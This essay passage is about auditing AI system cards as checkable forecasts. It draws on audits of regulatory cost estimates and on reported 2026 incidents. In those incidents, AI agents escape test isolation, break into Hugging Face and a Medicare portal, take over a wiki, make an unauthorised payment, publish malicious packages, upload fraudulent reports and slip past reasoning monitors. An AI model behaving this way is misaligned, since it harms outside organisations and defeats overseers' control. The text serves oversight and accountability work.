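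That correction is real, but it may not be large enough. In the journal version of the American audit, 17 estimates of total cost missed by more than the permitted margin, and 14 of those were too high. If each miss had a 50% chance of being too high, 14 or more of the 17 would be too high less than 1% of the time. With a 60% chance, this would happen about 5% of the time. An even higher chance would make the result less surprising, and the errors are probably not independent, so I consider the count only suggestive.

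Simpson also proposes a better test, which is to plot each rule's actual cost against its forecast and fit a straight line. If the forecasts are unbiased, the line should pass through zero with a slope of one. He found only 18 rules with usable total-cost figures, eight of them Dutch and one from EPA. The slope was 0.948, with a standard error of 0.084, and the line passed close enough to zero that he could not reject the hypothesis of no bias.

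With so few rules, however, the data are compatible with any slope from about 0.77 to 1.13, so this test might well miss actual costs that typically ran a fifth below the forecasts. Simpson warns in the journal version, *Do regulators overestimate the costs of regulation?* (2015), that failing to reject a hypothesis with limited and noisy data is not a strong argument for accepting it. He was more struck by how far off the individual forecasts were. One was about a fifth of the actual cost, and another was eleven times the actual cost.

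His argument shows that the average ratio isn't evidence of bias, but it doesn't weaken the evidence from individual rules, such as the missing reductions in the acid rain forecast or the coke-oven firms that didn't comply. Those errors had known causes, several of which would push the next estimate in the same direction.

### Which rules get studied

Economists study the rules that already have data. American power stations have to report their equipment, fuel and emissions in detail, and 11 of the 28 studies that Fraas and colleagues reviewed are about the sulphur dioxide programme. They could judge the direction of the error in total cost for only three of the 13 rules they covered. Two estimates were probably too high, and the sulphur dioxide estimate was about right for the early years. They decline to say whether EPA's cost estimates are generally too high or too low, which seems to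 me the only reasonable answer from three cases.

Which rules a study includes can also determine its result. Some rules put a price on pollution or let firms trade permits, so each firm can find its cheapest way of complying. Such rules are a tiny fraction of all regulation, but they make up eight of the 25 in the 1999 audit. Harrington and colleagues suggest that economists like to study them because economists invented them. The estimated unit cost was too high for seven of the eight. Without these rules, the apparent tendency to overestimate unit costs disappears, since five of the remaining 17 estimates were too high, six were too low and six were about right.

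After the same exercise, estimates of total costs were still more often too high than too low, by eight to two. This fits the explanation that incomplete compliance makes forecasts of total costs too high but does not affect forecasts of unit costs.

### What is known about benefits

OMB's 2005 review is the widest check on benefit estimates. It covers 47 federal rules from five agencies, and OMB could compare the actual benefits with the forecast for 39 of them. The forecast was too high for 19, too low for two and about right for 18. This tally overstates the agencies' accuracy, because 12 of the 18 accurate forecasts were for pesticide bans. OMB counted a ban as accurate by definition, since it removes the pesticide. Among the other 27 rules, the agencies overestimated the benefits of 19. The cost estimates in the same review were much more balanced, with 16 too high, 12 too low and 12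 about right.

OMB thinks this is what one should expect from organisations that produce information about their own actions. Harrington and Morgenstern (2004), in *Evaluating Regulatory Impact Analyses*, offer a more innocent explanation for OSHA, whose benefit forecasts were among the worst. OSHA's analysts have to assume that every firm will comply, and many firms don't. Both explanations are probably partly right. But assuming full compliance should inflate cost forecasts too, and those in OMB's sample show hardly any bias, so something else seems to be inflating the benefit forecasts. It could be that firms can check cost estimates against their own accounts, but have no similar record of the injuries a rule prevented.

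A later set of reviews by Resources for the Future found a smaller tendency to overestimate. According to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, forecasts overestimated the benefits of 10 of 22 rules or requirements by at least 25%, underestimated the benefits of six, and were relatively accurate for the other six.

These checks mostly stop at physical quantities, such as tons of pollution or numbers of injuries. If an agency forecasts that a rule will remove 1,000 tons of soot and save 50 lives, an auditor can measure the soot. But the number of lives saved depends on an estimate of how deadly soot is, and the benefit in dollars also depends on the value assigned to each life. Follow-up studies normally don't check either assumption. The agencies' own ranges suggest how much uncertainty this leaves in the benefits. For 88 major rules from the decade up to 2004, they estimated yearly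 costs of $35 billion to $39 billion and yearly benefits of $70 billion to $277 billion.

A rule can still be worth adopting when regulators have overestimated its benefits. When US regulators required cars to have a third brake light in the center of the rear, they overestimated the benefits by a factor of eight and underestimated the cost by a factor of two. The rule was therefore sixteen times less cost-effective than forecast, but OMB still considered it very cost-effective. By contrast, a later study found that OSHA's rules on logging, scaffolds and electric power generation had produced no benefits.

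## Turning a system card into a list of checkable forecasts

The forecasts in a system card are scattered among test scores and descriptions of safeguards, so somebody has to extract them before anyone can check them. An auditor can more easily find an agency's estimate of a rule's cost, because the agency prints it as a dollar figure. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published on 9 July, runs to about 80 pages and covers three models, Sol, Terra and Luna, of which Sol is the most capable.

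### Archiving the card

The auditor starts by saving the card as it stood at release, because developers keep editing. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) came out on 26 June with five headline points, and the July card has six. The added point includes a claim that Sol's cyber safeguards block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of earlier models, which an auditor with only the June file would miss. On 3 August OpenAI added a passage about automated attacks to the web page that is missing from the PDF of 9 July. Each statement therefore needs its own date, so that the auditor doesn't count text added in August as a forecast of events in July.

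OpenAI dated that addition, but developers often change documents without drawing attention to the change. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) compared successive versions of AI companies' safety frameworks and found that the companies' own accounts of their revisions did not identify 64% of the changes that affected a commitment. Nine times, a company replaced a file but kept the same web address or version label. An auditor should save the change log but not rely on it to identify every change.

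The saved copy should be the original file, not just extracted text, and should be stored with a hash (a short code that changes if anyone alters the file). ConductAtlas' *Artifact of a Superseded Extractor* (2026) withdraws a change the site had recorded in OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5, because the site's own software for reading web pages had created the difference.

The same model name can refer to more than one version. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026), ChatGPT received new versions of Sol and Luna on 6 August, while the coding tool Codex kept the July versions under the same names. A user who complains about "GPT-5.6 Sol" in September could mean either version. OpenAI's *Deployment safety*, the index page for its cards, also lists later updates and addenda as separate documents, so the auditor has to watch the index as well as the card.

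### Marking and sorting the statements

Next, the auditor marks every statement about how the model will behave after release, what it can do, how people could misuse it or how well the safeguards will hold. One sentence may contain several. The first headline point of the GPT-5.6 card makes five claims:

- The models are below the highest level of cyber risk.
- Sol and Terra can find vulnerabilities and pieces of exploits.
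- They could not carry out complete attacks on hardened targets in tests.
- GPT-5.6 goes beyond what users intended more often than GPT-5.5.
- It still does so at a low rate.

Any of these could be true while another is false, so each gets its own entry. If the card repeats a claim, the list includes it only once, in its most specific wording.

How finely the auditor splits the statements affects the result. If a developer makes one true forecast and one false one, its success rate is 50%, but splitting the true forecast into three raises the rate to 75%. Zhu's figure of 64% fell to 49% when the unit was a whole section of a framework instead of a single commitment. The auditor therefore has to write down the rule for splitting before anyone starts counting.

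For each entry, the auditor records:

- the subject, meaning which version of which model, in which product
- the quantity, meaning what someone would count, and per what
- the conditions, such as whether the ordinary safeguards are on
- the outcome window
- the evidence that would settle the matter, and who holds it

If the card doesn't supply one of these, the auditor leaves it blank instead of guessing. The entries then fall into six kinds.

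| Kind | Example from the GPT-5.6 card | What could contradict it |
|---|---|---|
| Rate | About 8.6 in 100,000 conversation turns with Sol will break the harassment policy | A clearly different rate in use |
| Direction of change | GPT-5.6 goes beyond the user's intent more often than GPT-5.5 | An equal or lower rate in use |
| Capability limit | The models are below the Critical cyber level | Somebody using a model to do what the definition describes |
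| Safeguard claim | If an attacker completes one step towards severe harm, safeguards will still stop the model from allowing it | Severe harm with the model's help |
| Verbal risk level | Rates of overreaching behaviour "remain low" | Depends on the meaning of "low" |
| Plain test result | Sol scored 43.5% on a test of correcting laboratory protocols | Nothing that happens after release |

Some forecasts in a system card come from someone other than the developer. The UK's AI Security Institute tested GPT-5.6 for universal jailbreaks, which are methods of getting past the safeguards that work on many different forbidden requests. It found some for cyber tasks in every round, often within hours. OpenAI worked to block the ones it knew about before launch, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones. The auditor should record that forecast under the institute's name. If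 it comes true, OpenAI's safeguard claim in the table may still hold, because that claim is about severe harm and a jailbreak is only one step towards it.

### Coding everything twice

Sorting statements takes judgement, so two people should do it separately, using the same written rules, and finish before anyone looks up the outcomes. Someone who knows that a model later carried out a serious attack will find it hard to decide impartially whether "unable in testing" was a forecast. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) similarly recommends that developers publicly register their expected results and decision rules before running an evaluation.

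The simplest measure of agreement is the percentage of statements that both coders put in the same category. It can mislead when one category is much larger than the others. In one of Zhu's checks, a second round of coding matched the existing codes 93% of the time on whether a change was material. But about 93% of the changes were material, so coders who assigned labels at random in those proportions would have agreed about 87% of the time. System cards pose the same problem because much of their content is plain test results.

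Two common measures correct for this. Cohen's kappa compares two coders, and Krippendorff's alpha works for any number. Alpha is

α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance),

so it is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. In Zhu's check it was only 0.43. Krippendorff's minimum for even tentative conclusions is 0.667.

If alpha is too low, the auditor should find out which categories the coders confuse. Zhu's coders disagreed mostly about whether a company had announced a change fully or only in part. When Zhu merged those two categories, raw agreement in one sample rose from 76% to 94%. With system cards, the hardest distinction will probably be between a plain test result and a capability limit. If coders can't agree on it, the auditor can publish the success rate with the disputed statements classified each way.

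Language models can do this work cheaply, and they often agree with one another. In *To Copilot and Beyond* (2026), a study of what software developers want from AI, models from three companies sorted survey answers into themes and agreed with an alpha between 0.81 and 0.97. The models may agree only because they interpret text similarly. In Zhu's study, two Claude models coded how companies had announced changes. Their agreement score was 0.79 with each other but only about 0.6 with Zhu's final codes. No second person coded the documents, so it is hard to tell whether Zhu or the models were right. At least one coder should be a person who didn't write the coding rules.

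Publishing the reasons for each code also helps, because readers can then dispute it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) gives 780 scores across twelve companies, each with a supporting quotation and an explanation. But its second reviewers looked at scores a colleague had already given, which is a weaker check than scoring from scratch.

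### Words such as "low" and "unlikely"

Readers disagree widely about what these words mean. *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health* (Andreadis, Chan and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 33 studies of how lay people understand medical risks and prefer to be told about them. On average, people took "unlikely" to mean about 18%, but individual answers ranged from 0 to 85%. They took "rare" to mean 10% on average, with answers from 0 to 80%, whereas European guidelines for drug labels use the word for side effects that occur in 0.01% to 0.1% of cases.

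Experts who use these words in their own forecasts also disagree about what they mean. Ebert, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale*, asked 19 professional avalanche forecasters in Scotland how many slopes out of 100 would avalanche if an avalanche was "likely". Their answers ranged from 8 to 64, and ten of the 19 said 50 or fewer. For the official danger level "low", the forecasters' median estimate of the chance that a person crossing a steep slope would set off an avalanche was 2%, while the median among the hikers, skiers and others who use the forecasts was 5%. Ebert and colleagues used accident data to estimate the chance at very roughly 0.1% across all danger levels.

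Several organisations have assigned numbers to such words, but not the same numbers. According to *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, "likely" means 66–100% to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change and 60–90% to NATO. *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) notes that US intelligence agencies use "very unlikely" for 5–20%, yet a 5% chance of a catastrophe would alarm most people. An auditor can't hold an AI developer to a scale that it never adopted, and publishing a scale isn't enough. The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* cites experiments in which readers who had the conversion table interpreted the words only slightly more consistently. Developers should therefore put the number next to the word.

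If the card defines "low", the auditor uses that definition. If it doesn't, the coders should write down the strictest and most generous reasonable meanings of the word, again before they see any outcomes. Suppose they choose one in 10,000 and one in 100. A rate below one in 10,000 then confirms the forecast, and a rate above one in 100 contradicts it. Anything in between leaves it undecided, and that range is wide because the developer committed itself to so little.

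How a developer uses "low" elsewhere may not show what it means by the word in a forecast. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* cites reviews in which individuals differed from one another but were each fairly consistent in how they read such words, though it adds that other studies dispute this consistency. The word's meaning also depends on context. Elsewhere in the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI calls a rate "low" when 0.07% of responses contain forbidden sexual content, but few users would accept an assistant that deleted their files at that rate.

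### Statements nobody can check, and harms nobody mentioned

The auditor keeps forecasts that nobody can check on the list and notes why each one can't be checked. If the auditor left them out, as was done for the 79% success rate in the British environmental audit, a developer could improve its score by writing more vaguely. The auditor removes plain test results, which aren't forecasts. The audit should then report how many of the checkable forecasts came true and what share of all the card's forecasts were checkable.

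Harms that the card never mentions need a separate list, because the card makes no statement about them to score. The auditor should draw up this list at release, because the harm will seem obvious after an accident. One workable rule is to include any serious harm that another leading developer was already tracking. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies monitored two to four kinds of catastrophic risk and did not explain why they left out others. Google DeepMind was the only one to cover weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and the automation of AI research. The GPT-5.6 card has no section on persuasion or manipulation, so by this rule manipulation belongs on the list for that card.

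Leaving out a harm is a mistake only if the harm occurs. But without a list of omitted harms, a company could get a perfect record by publishing only one safe prediction. Risks that a company openly dismisses belong on the main list instead, because the dismissal gives the auditor something to check. For example, Cohere's framework excludes nuclear and radiological risks because it considers the research on them immature, which implies a forecast that these risks don't need tracking.

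### Three statements from the GPT-5.6 card

| | Below the Critical cyber level | No autonomous end-to-end attacks on hardened targets in testing | Overreaching behaviour remains low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind | Capability limit | Plain test result | Verbal risk level |
| Subject | Sol, Terra and Luna | Sol and Terra | GPT-5.6, though the simulation covers only Sol |
| Quantity | Any ability that meets OpenAI's definition of Critical | Complete attacks during tests | Overreaching actions, with no number for "low" |
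| Conditions | Not stated | Tests before release | Coding tasks, mostly inside OpenAI |
| Outcome window | None | Closed before release | None |
| Evidence | A documented exploit or attack of the defined kind | Test logs | Records of use, which OpenAI holds |
| Result | Open to contradiction, but hard to confirm | Forecasts nothing | Unauditable as worded |

Under OpenAI's definition, a model reaches the Critical level if either it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, critical systems without human help, or it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal. Whether later events met either condition depends heavily on what "many" and "hardened" mean, so the coders have to define both words in advance.

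In the UK institute's testing, Sol completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in seven of ten attempts. On another network, which had antivirus software on every machine and old protocols switched off, it reached step 21 of 23 in three of ten attempts but never finished. Someone who counts the second network as "hardened" will think Sol came close to a complete attack on a hardened target, but the institute stressed that both networks were simpler than real ones.

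The card gives no figure for the "low" rate of overreaching behaviour and doesn't define what the rate is a share of. OpenAI's monitor grades misaligned actions from 0 to 4, and the card mostly concerns grade 3, which covers actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without permission or disabling monitoring systems. If one turn in 1,000 contained such an action, that would sound rare, but a coding task of 100 turns would have about a 10% chance of containing at least one, assuming the turns are independent.

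An auditable version could read as follows, with invented figures:

> Between 9 July and 9 October 2026, OpenAI will take a random sample of 100,000 Codex sessions in which outside customers use the July version of GPT-5.6 Sol with its default safeguards. There is a 90% probability that OpenAI's monitor, unchanged since release, will find a grade 3 action in fewer than 50 of them. OpenAI will publish the count by 9 November.

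The monitor has to stay unchanged because OpenAI has already changed its grades once, and warns that the new grades are not directly comparable with those in earlier cards. The new version of the forecast is narrower than the original, since a monitor misses some bad actions. It also covers outside customers, whereas OpenAI presents its own results mainly as evidence about use inside the company. But two people with the same records would agree on whether the new forecast came true.

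### Whether a report of tests is a forecast at all

A developer could correctly object that the plain test results in a system card aren't predictions about the future. OpenAI warns that some of its tests are deliberately difficult and that their error rates don't represent ordinary use, so it would be unfair to treat those rates as forecasts.

But OpenAI concluded from the tests that the GPT-5.6 models were safe enough to release. According to the card, an internal report on the safeguards informed the company's decision that they were sufficient for general availability. Whether they are sufficient depends on what people do with the models after release. The claim about the Critical level also goes further than the tests. OpenAI describes its evaluations as a lower bound on what the models can do, and it ruled out Critical for Terra and Luna because they were weaker than Sol on other tests.

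The August update involved the same kind of inference. The new version of Sol did significantly worse than its predecessor on a test with simulated conversations about self-harm. OpenAI released it anyway, after experiments with live users showed no increase in bad responses, and said it would keep monitoring to explain the difference. This was a reasonable way to weigh the evidence, but it relied on a forecast that bad responses would not become more common after release.

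The auditor should write out an implied forecast like this one, mark it as inferred, and let the developer correct the wording before anyone checks the outcome. OpenAI might reply that "below Critical" means only that its own testers didn't get the models to do anything that dangerous. The auditor would then classify the statement as a test result, and readers would know that the card contains no forecast of what attackers could do with the models.

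## Establishing what happened and whether it tests the forecast

After listing the forecasts, the auditor has to find out what happened and decide which events test which forecasts. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both reported that their models had broken into real organisations' computer systems. These incidents contradict fewer of the forecasts published in the companies' system cards than one might expect, because in most cases the company was testing the model with its usual safeguards switched off, and some of the models were never released to the public.

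### Where outcome data come from

| Source | Who controls it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Production logs | The developer, or a business that runs the model for its own customers | Conversations that privacy settings or contracts put off limits, and harm that happens after the conversation |
| Developers' incident disclosures | The developer | Incidents it hasn't found or doesn't think worth reporting |
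| Misuse reports | The developer | Misuse it didn't detect |
| Public incident databases | Editors outside the companies | Anything that nobody made public |
| User studies | Researchers | Rare harms, and harms to people who aren't users |
| Outside testing | The tester, within the access the developer allows | Uses that the tester didn't think of |

Only production logs can show how often a model misbehaves, because they also record the conversations in which nothing went wrong. OpenAI has used AI models to search these logs for problems that nobody had thought to look for. The models find conversations in which the user's mood got worse, then check whether ChatGPT caused this. These conversations were about twice as likely to contain a breach of OpenAI's rules for its models. The search covers only users whose settings let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and it tends to miss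 harms that users enjoy.

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. The new version flattered people so much that OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later. OpenAI later reported that the update had done well in its standard tests and in a trial with a small share of live users. Some expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead. None of the tests that decided the release measured sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear, so an auditor who used the same figures as outcome data would have called the update a success. OpenAI relied on a similar live trial when it released the August version of Sol.

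*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US standards agency NIST, draws on three workshops and 87 papers to list the weaknesses of monitoring after release. There are no trusted standards for monitoring, and it is often unclear what to measure. Logs may contain personal data that a company cannot legally share without consent, and promises to business customers may also prevent sharing. Developers may not know what a customer has built with their model.

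Developers also decide which incidents to disclose, unless a law obliges them to report. In 2026 OpenAI's agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves) spent about two months using DseWiki, a nearly abandoned German programming wiki, as a message board. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), it was only after outside researchers published a report in September that OpenAI admitted it hadn't disclosed this. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* reports the company's explanation that it had considered the episode similar to examples it had already shared. The company added that neither it nor the wider field had a clear standard for what to report. That may well be true, but then the number of incidents a company discloses depends as much on its threshold for disclosure as on its models.

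Misuse reports have a similar limit. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) presents case studies of operations that the company identified and disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. These cases can contradict a forecast that nobody will misuse the model in a particular way, but they can't show what share of misuse the safeguards stopped, because nobody knows how many operations went unnoticed.

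A developer's expectations also affect what it detects. PulseAugur's *OpenAI shares lessons learned on AI safety and misuse from model deployment* summarises a 2022 account by OpenAI, whose main finding was that real misuse often differed from what the company had feared. OpenAI had designed its early detection around risks such as misleading political content from GPT-3. It then found people using the model to advertise dubious medical products and to act out racist fantasies, neither of which had featured prominently in its risk assessments. OpenAI may have missed other unexpected misuse that its detection wasn't designed to catch.

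Developers don't control public incident databases, but these databases depend heavily on the news, as one of NIST's workshop participants complained. Each also has its own criteria for what counts as an incident. The break-in at Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data, appears in OECD's *OpenAI Rogue AI Agent Hacks Hugging Face and Modal Labs Customer* (2026), a July entry in its incident monitor. It appears again in OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki* (2026), from September, so an auditor who counted entries would count it at least twice. The reported size of a single event can also vary by source. For the wiki takeover, Fortune (2026) reported more than 15,000 edits by AI agents, SiliconANGLE roughly 17,000 posts, and the OECD over 18,000 messages.

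Some incident catalogues draw on the documents being audited. *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases, many of them from system cards. Checking a card's forecasts against cases taken from that card would be circular.

Studies of users can find harms that transcripts don't show, such as a false belief that someone keeps for months. These studies may be the most neglected source of evidence. Rao and colleagues found that the human side of monitoring took up more of the discussion in their workshops than in the literature, and suggest that it is underexplored.

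Outside testers can find things that are not in the developer's records. In one such case, mentioned in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during the institute's own tests. Most outsiders have less access than the institute. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) notes that independent researchers can usually only send a system inputs and study its outputs, and concludes that no single party sees everything.

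### Why an absence of reports is weak evidence

A harm that nobody reports may still have happened. Silence is stronger evidence that it didn't happen if someone would probably have noticed and reported it. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has caused a certain harm. If someone would notice and report such a harm nine times in ten, silence lowers the chance to about 9%. If someone would do so only three times in ten, silence lowers it only to about 41%.

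Evidence from 2026 suggests that the lower figure is more realistic, at least within a few months of the event. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic found its models had broken into the systems of three organisations. Anthropic managed to reach two of them, and neither had noticed the break-in.

The developers were slow too. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, counted 19 cases on OpenAI's disclosure page by mid-October. Most had happened in May or June, months before OpenAI discovered or disclosed them. The four cases it added in October were all from June, and it had learned of three of them only in August or September. An audit that closed at the end of July would have missed those three.

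Sometimes people notice the harm but not the cause. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had broken into its systems, and OpenAI connected the break-in with its own models four days later. During those four days, nobody tracking harm caused by AI models would have known to count this break-in.

Automated monitors also have blind spots, which may be worst where the model's behaviour is worst. After the incidents, Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's written reasoning. They would have missed Anthropic's most serious case, because the model insisted that its surroundings were simulated and the monitor accepted this. In October, an AI model that OpenAI uses as a grader tried to upload fraudulent reports of its findings in an evaluation. *Documented AI Agent Incidents* reports that no agent in its cases effectively disabled monitoring or erased the evidence. This is only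 partly reassuring, because a case whose evidence had been erased would be hard to document.

A lack of reported incidents is stronger evidence when somebody has searched for them and can show that the search works. Anthropic first searched 141,006 test runs and found three incidents. It later realised that it had left out a set of transcripts, and found a fourth incident among them. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found the same four incidents and no others as serious. If the scan could detect only half of such incidents, it would have found all four about 6% of the time, so it probably detects more than half. Even this estimate may be too high, because the four known incidents may have been the easiest to find. The transcripts that Anthropic lists also come largely from testing and training, so the result is weak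 evidence of what happens when customers use the models.

### Deciding whether an event tests a forecast

An event tests a forecast only if it involves the model the forecast was about. Two versions can share a name, as the July and August versions of Sol did, and a company may have unreleased models that resemble a released one. A similar model's behaviour may be a reason to doubt a forecast but can't confirm or contradict it.

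Whether the safeguards have to be the same depends on the kind of forecast. If a developer predicts that filters will stop an attack, an attack with the filters switched off doesn't test that prediction. But if the developer predicts that the model isn't capable of the attack, a test without filters is a better check than ordinary use, because filters can hide what the model can do. Access matters in the same way. If a model misbehaves when staff give it unusual tools, that is weak evidence about a forecast for customers who don't have those tools.

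The event must also have happened inside the outcome window, regardless of when it was discovered. On 26 June, a model from the GPT-5.6 Sol family made an unauthorised payment from a cryptocurrency wallet during a test. OpenAI discovered this in September. The payment happened almost two weeks before the July card was released, but dating it by its discovery would make it look like a failure after the release. Because discoveries come late, the auditor should wait some months after the window closes before scoring anything, and should reopen the score if an old incident comes to light.

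If a predicted harm didn't happen, the auditor should find out who acted on the prediction. OpenAI calls the Hugging Face incident a "warning shot". It paused part of its training, isolated its test systems more strictly and extended its monitoring. As with the forecast of odour at the mineral sands plant, a year without another break-out would not show that the warning was a false alarm, because these measures may have prevented one.

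An AI auditor has an advantage over someone who studies dams, because a developer can rerun the model with different precautions. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to break into infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. But reruns only give estimates, and the developer controls them. When Anthropic recreated its worst incident in a simulation, its newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that the situation was simulated, so it is hard to know what they would have done in a real one.

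The auditor then needs to know whether the harm was within the scope of the assessment, and can give one of four verdicts:

- The card was *wrong* if it made a forecast that covers the event, and the event contradicts it.
- It was *silent* if the event shows something about the model that the card should have covered and didn't.
- It was *inapplicable* if the event involved another model, other conditions or another period.
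- The result is *undecided* if the card's wording is too loose to tell.

The third verdict is the easiest to abuse, because a developer that defines its scope narrowly enough can call every embarrassing event inapplicable. The audit should therefore list those events and say why each was excluded. The criteria must also be fixed in advance, since people can agree on all the facts and still disagree about the verdict. Vadlamani and colleagues recall the dispute over COMPAS, a tool that American courts used to predict reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica found it unfair to Black defendants because of its false alarms, while the developer defended it under a different definition of fairness.

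### The break-ins of 2026

The table gives the verdicts for six incidents, with the Hugging Face case split in two because it involved two OpenAI models. The models, dates and settings come from the companies' own reports, except in the Medicare case.

| Incident | Model | Date | Setting | Verdict on the card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, main break-in | Internal OpenAI research model | July 2026 | Cybersecurity test with reduced safeguards | Inapplicable |
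| Hugging Face, smaller part | GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | The same | Undecided on capability, inapplicable on safeguards |
| Medicare statistics portal | Not established | 18 June 2026 | Research task | Inapplicable for GPT-5.6 |
| Malicious software package | Claude Mythos 5 | April to July 2026 | Cybersecurity test without cyber safeguards | Silent on severity |
| Attack on a company with the target's name | Claude Opus 4.7 | April to July 2026 | The same | Silent on severity |
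| Attack on an unrelated company | Internal Anthropic research model | April to July 2026 | The same | Inapplicable |
| Break-in after the model couldn't abort its task | Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | January 2026 | The same | Inapplicable to the released version |

**Hugging Face.** OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the incident to May, when the company was training research models it didn't intend to release. Agents found ways to reach the internet and leave one another messages, although OpenAI had meant to prevent both. An internal team saw some of this in late May, but the people who handled a resulting outage in July didn't grasp its significance. OpenAI then resumed a very difficult cybersecurity test. Agents that were stuck on their tasks reached the internet again, shared their discoveries and searched other companies' systems for answers.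 By 12 July they had extensive access to Hugging Face's servers.

The GPT-5.6 card came out on 9 July, so the timing fits, but the model that did most of the damage isn't one of the three the card covers. OpenAI describes that model as comparable in scale to Sol, so a careless auditor might treat the two as the same.

Sol played a smaller part. Its agents reproduced one of the attacks and copied some private test data from Hugging Face to a public page. Although this involved the model the card covers and happened after the card's date, it didn't test OpenAI's claim that its safeguards would still stop an attacker who had completed one step, because the usual safeguards were off. One episode, however bad, also can't settle the claim that overreaching behaviour "remains low".

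The claim that Sol is below the Critical cyber level is the most interesting, because the missing safeguards would not excuse it if it were wrong. But OpenAI's definition of Critical requires a model to find unknown flaws or devise new attacks by itself. Sol's agents repeated an attack while agents were sharing what they knew, which shows more about what the group could do than about what Sol could do alone. I would leave the claim undecided.

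OpenAI says the card did report early signs of agents using the internet in unintended ways, though such signs fall far short of a break-in at another company.

The forecast that failed most clearly was about the test environment. OpenAI had tested and validated the isolated systems in which its agents worked, and it ran the test assuming that those systems would contain the agents. A card about a product for customers would not normally include this kind of forecast about a safeguard, so an auditor who checks only the predictions in the cards would miss it. Harm during testing therefore belongs on the list of omitted harms.

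**Medicare.** According to the AI Incident Database, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines got past repeated blocks on Australia's Medicare statistics portal. It opened non-public files and wrote files to an internal server, but Australian authorities knew of no personal information it had seen. The breach became public in September (Coker, 2026, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*). *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’* (Kobie, 2026) described officials' anger at the delay.

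The database's summary leaves out which model was involved and whether the agent was in training, under test or working for a customer. But the date rules out the GPT-5.6 card, whose first version appeared eight days later. If the agent was an earlier released model, the auditor should check that model's card, but an internal model may not have one.

OpenAI's disclosure page includes a similar case, also from June, in which an internal model downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from an unnamed government website. This could be the same event as the Medicare case. Unless OpenAI confirms that it is, the auditor should keep the two cases separate, note the possible overlap, and avoid filling gaps in the Medicare case with the model and setting from the other one.

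Anthropic's four cases all happened in cybersecurity tests that the same outside partner had built. Anthropic told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software library, and 15 real systems installed it. Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target.

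Whether the incidents count against the cards depends on why they happened, and Anthropic changed its mind about the cause. In July it thought they were closer to an operational failure, because the models had believed that everything they reached was part of the exercise. If so, the incidents reveal little about the models and don't count against the cards. By September, after rerunning parts of the transcripts with altered evidence, Anthropic had concluded that the models were reckless and interpreted the evidence in ways that justified carrying on. Earlier cards had described milder forms of both faults. The company acknowledged that its pre-release checks "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present".

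I think "silent" is the fair verdict for Mythos 5 and Opus 4.7, because their cards described the right kind of fault but not how serious it could be. For the internal model, the auditor has no released model to check against, although Anthropic's risk reports do cover some models that only its staff use. The internal model stopped its attack when it realised that the target was real, but it carried on in most of Anthropic's reruns, which shows the danger of reading too much into one good outcome.

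A forecast that such behaviour is rare could still have been correct despite all of this. The first three incidents involved six of the 141,006 runs that Anthropic reviewed, or about four in 100,000. Yet in a test that recreated the circumstances, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. The two figures measure different things, so a forecast of rarity is hard to check unless it specifies the circumstances.

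Anthropic's September assessment also makes a new forecast that these behaviours are unlikely to arise in ordinary use, where nobody is telling Claude to carry out a cyberattack. It gives no rate or time period, so an auditor should ask for both now, before there are outcomes to judge the forecast against.

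## Scoring the forecasts, including those about rare events

Few forecasts turn out exactly right, so the auditor has to measure how far off each one was. If a company forecasts 10 harmful replies per 100,000 turns and its monitor later detects 11, the forecast was excellent, though not exact. The right measure depends on whether the company forecast a rate, a change or a probability.

### Rates and changes

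The difference between forecast and outcome is a poor measure of error for rates. A miss of 10 per 100,000 hardly matters if the company forecast 300, but matters a lot if it forecast 1. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's study of its own forecasts, mostly uses multiplicative error instead, which is the larger of the forecast and the outcome divided by the smaller.

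Multiplicative error doesn't show whether the forecast was too high or too low. For that the auditor can use the log ratio:

log ratio = log₂(outcome ÷ forecast)

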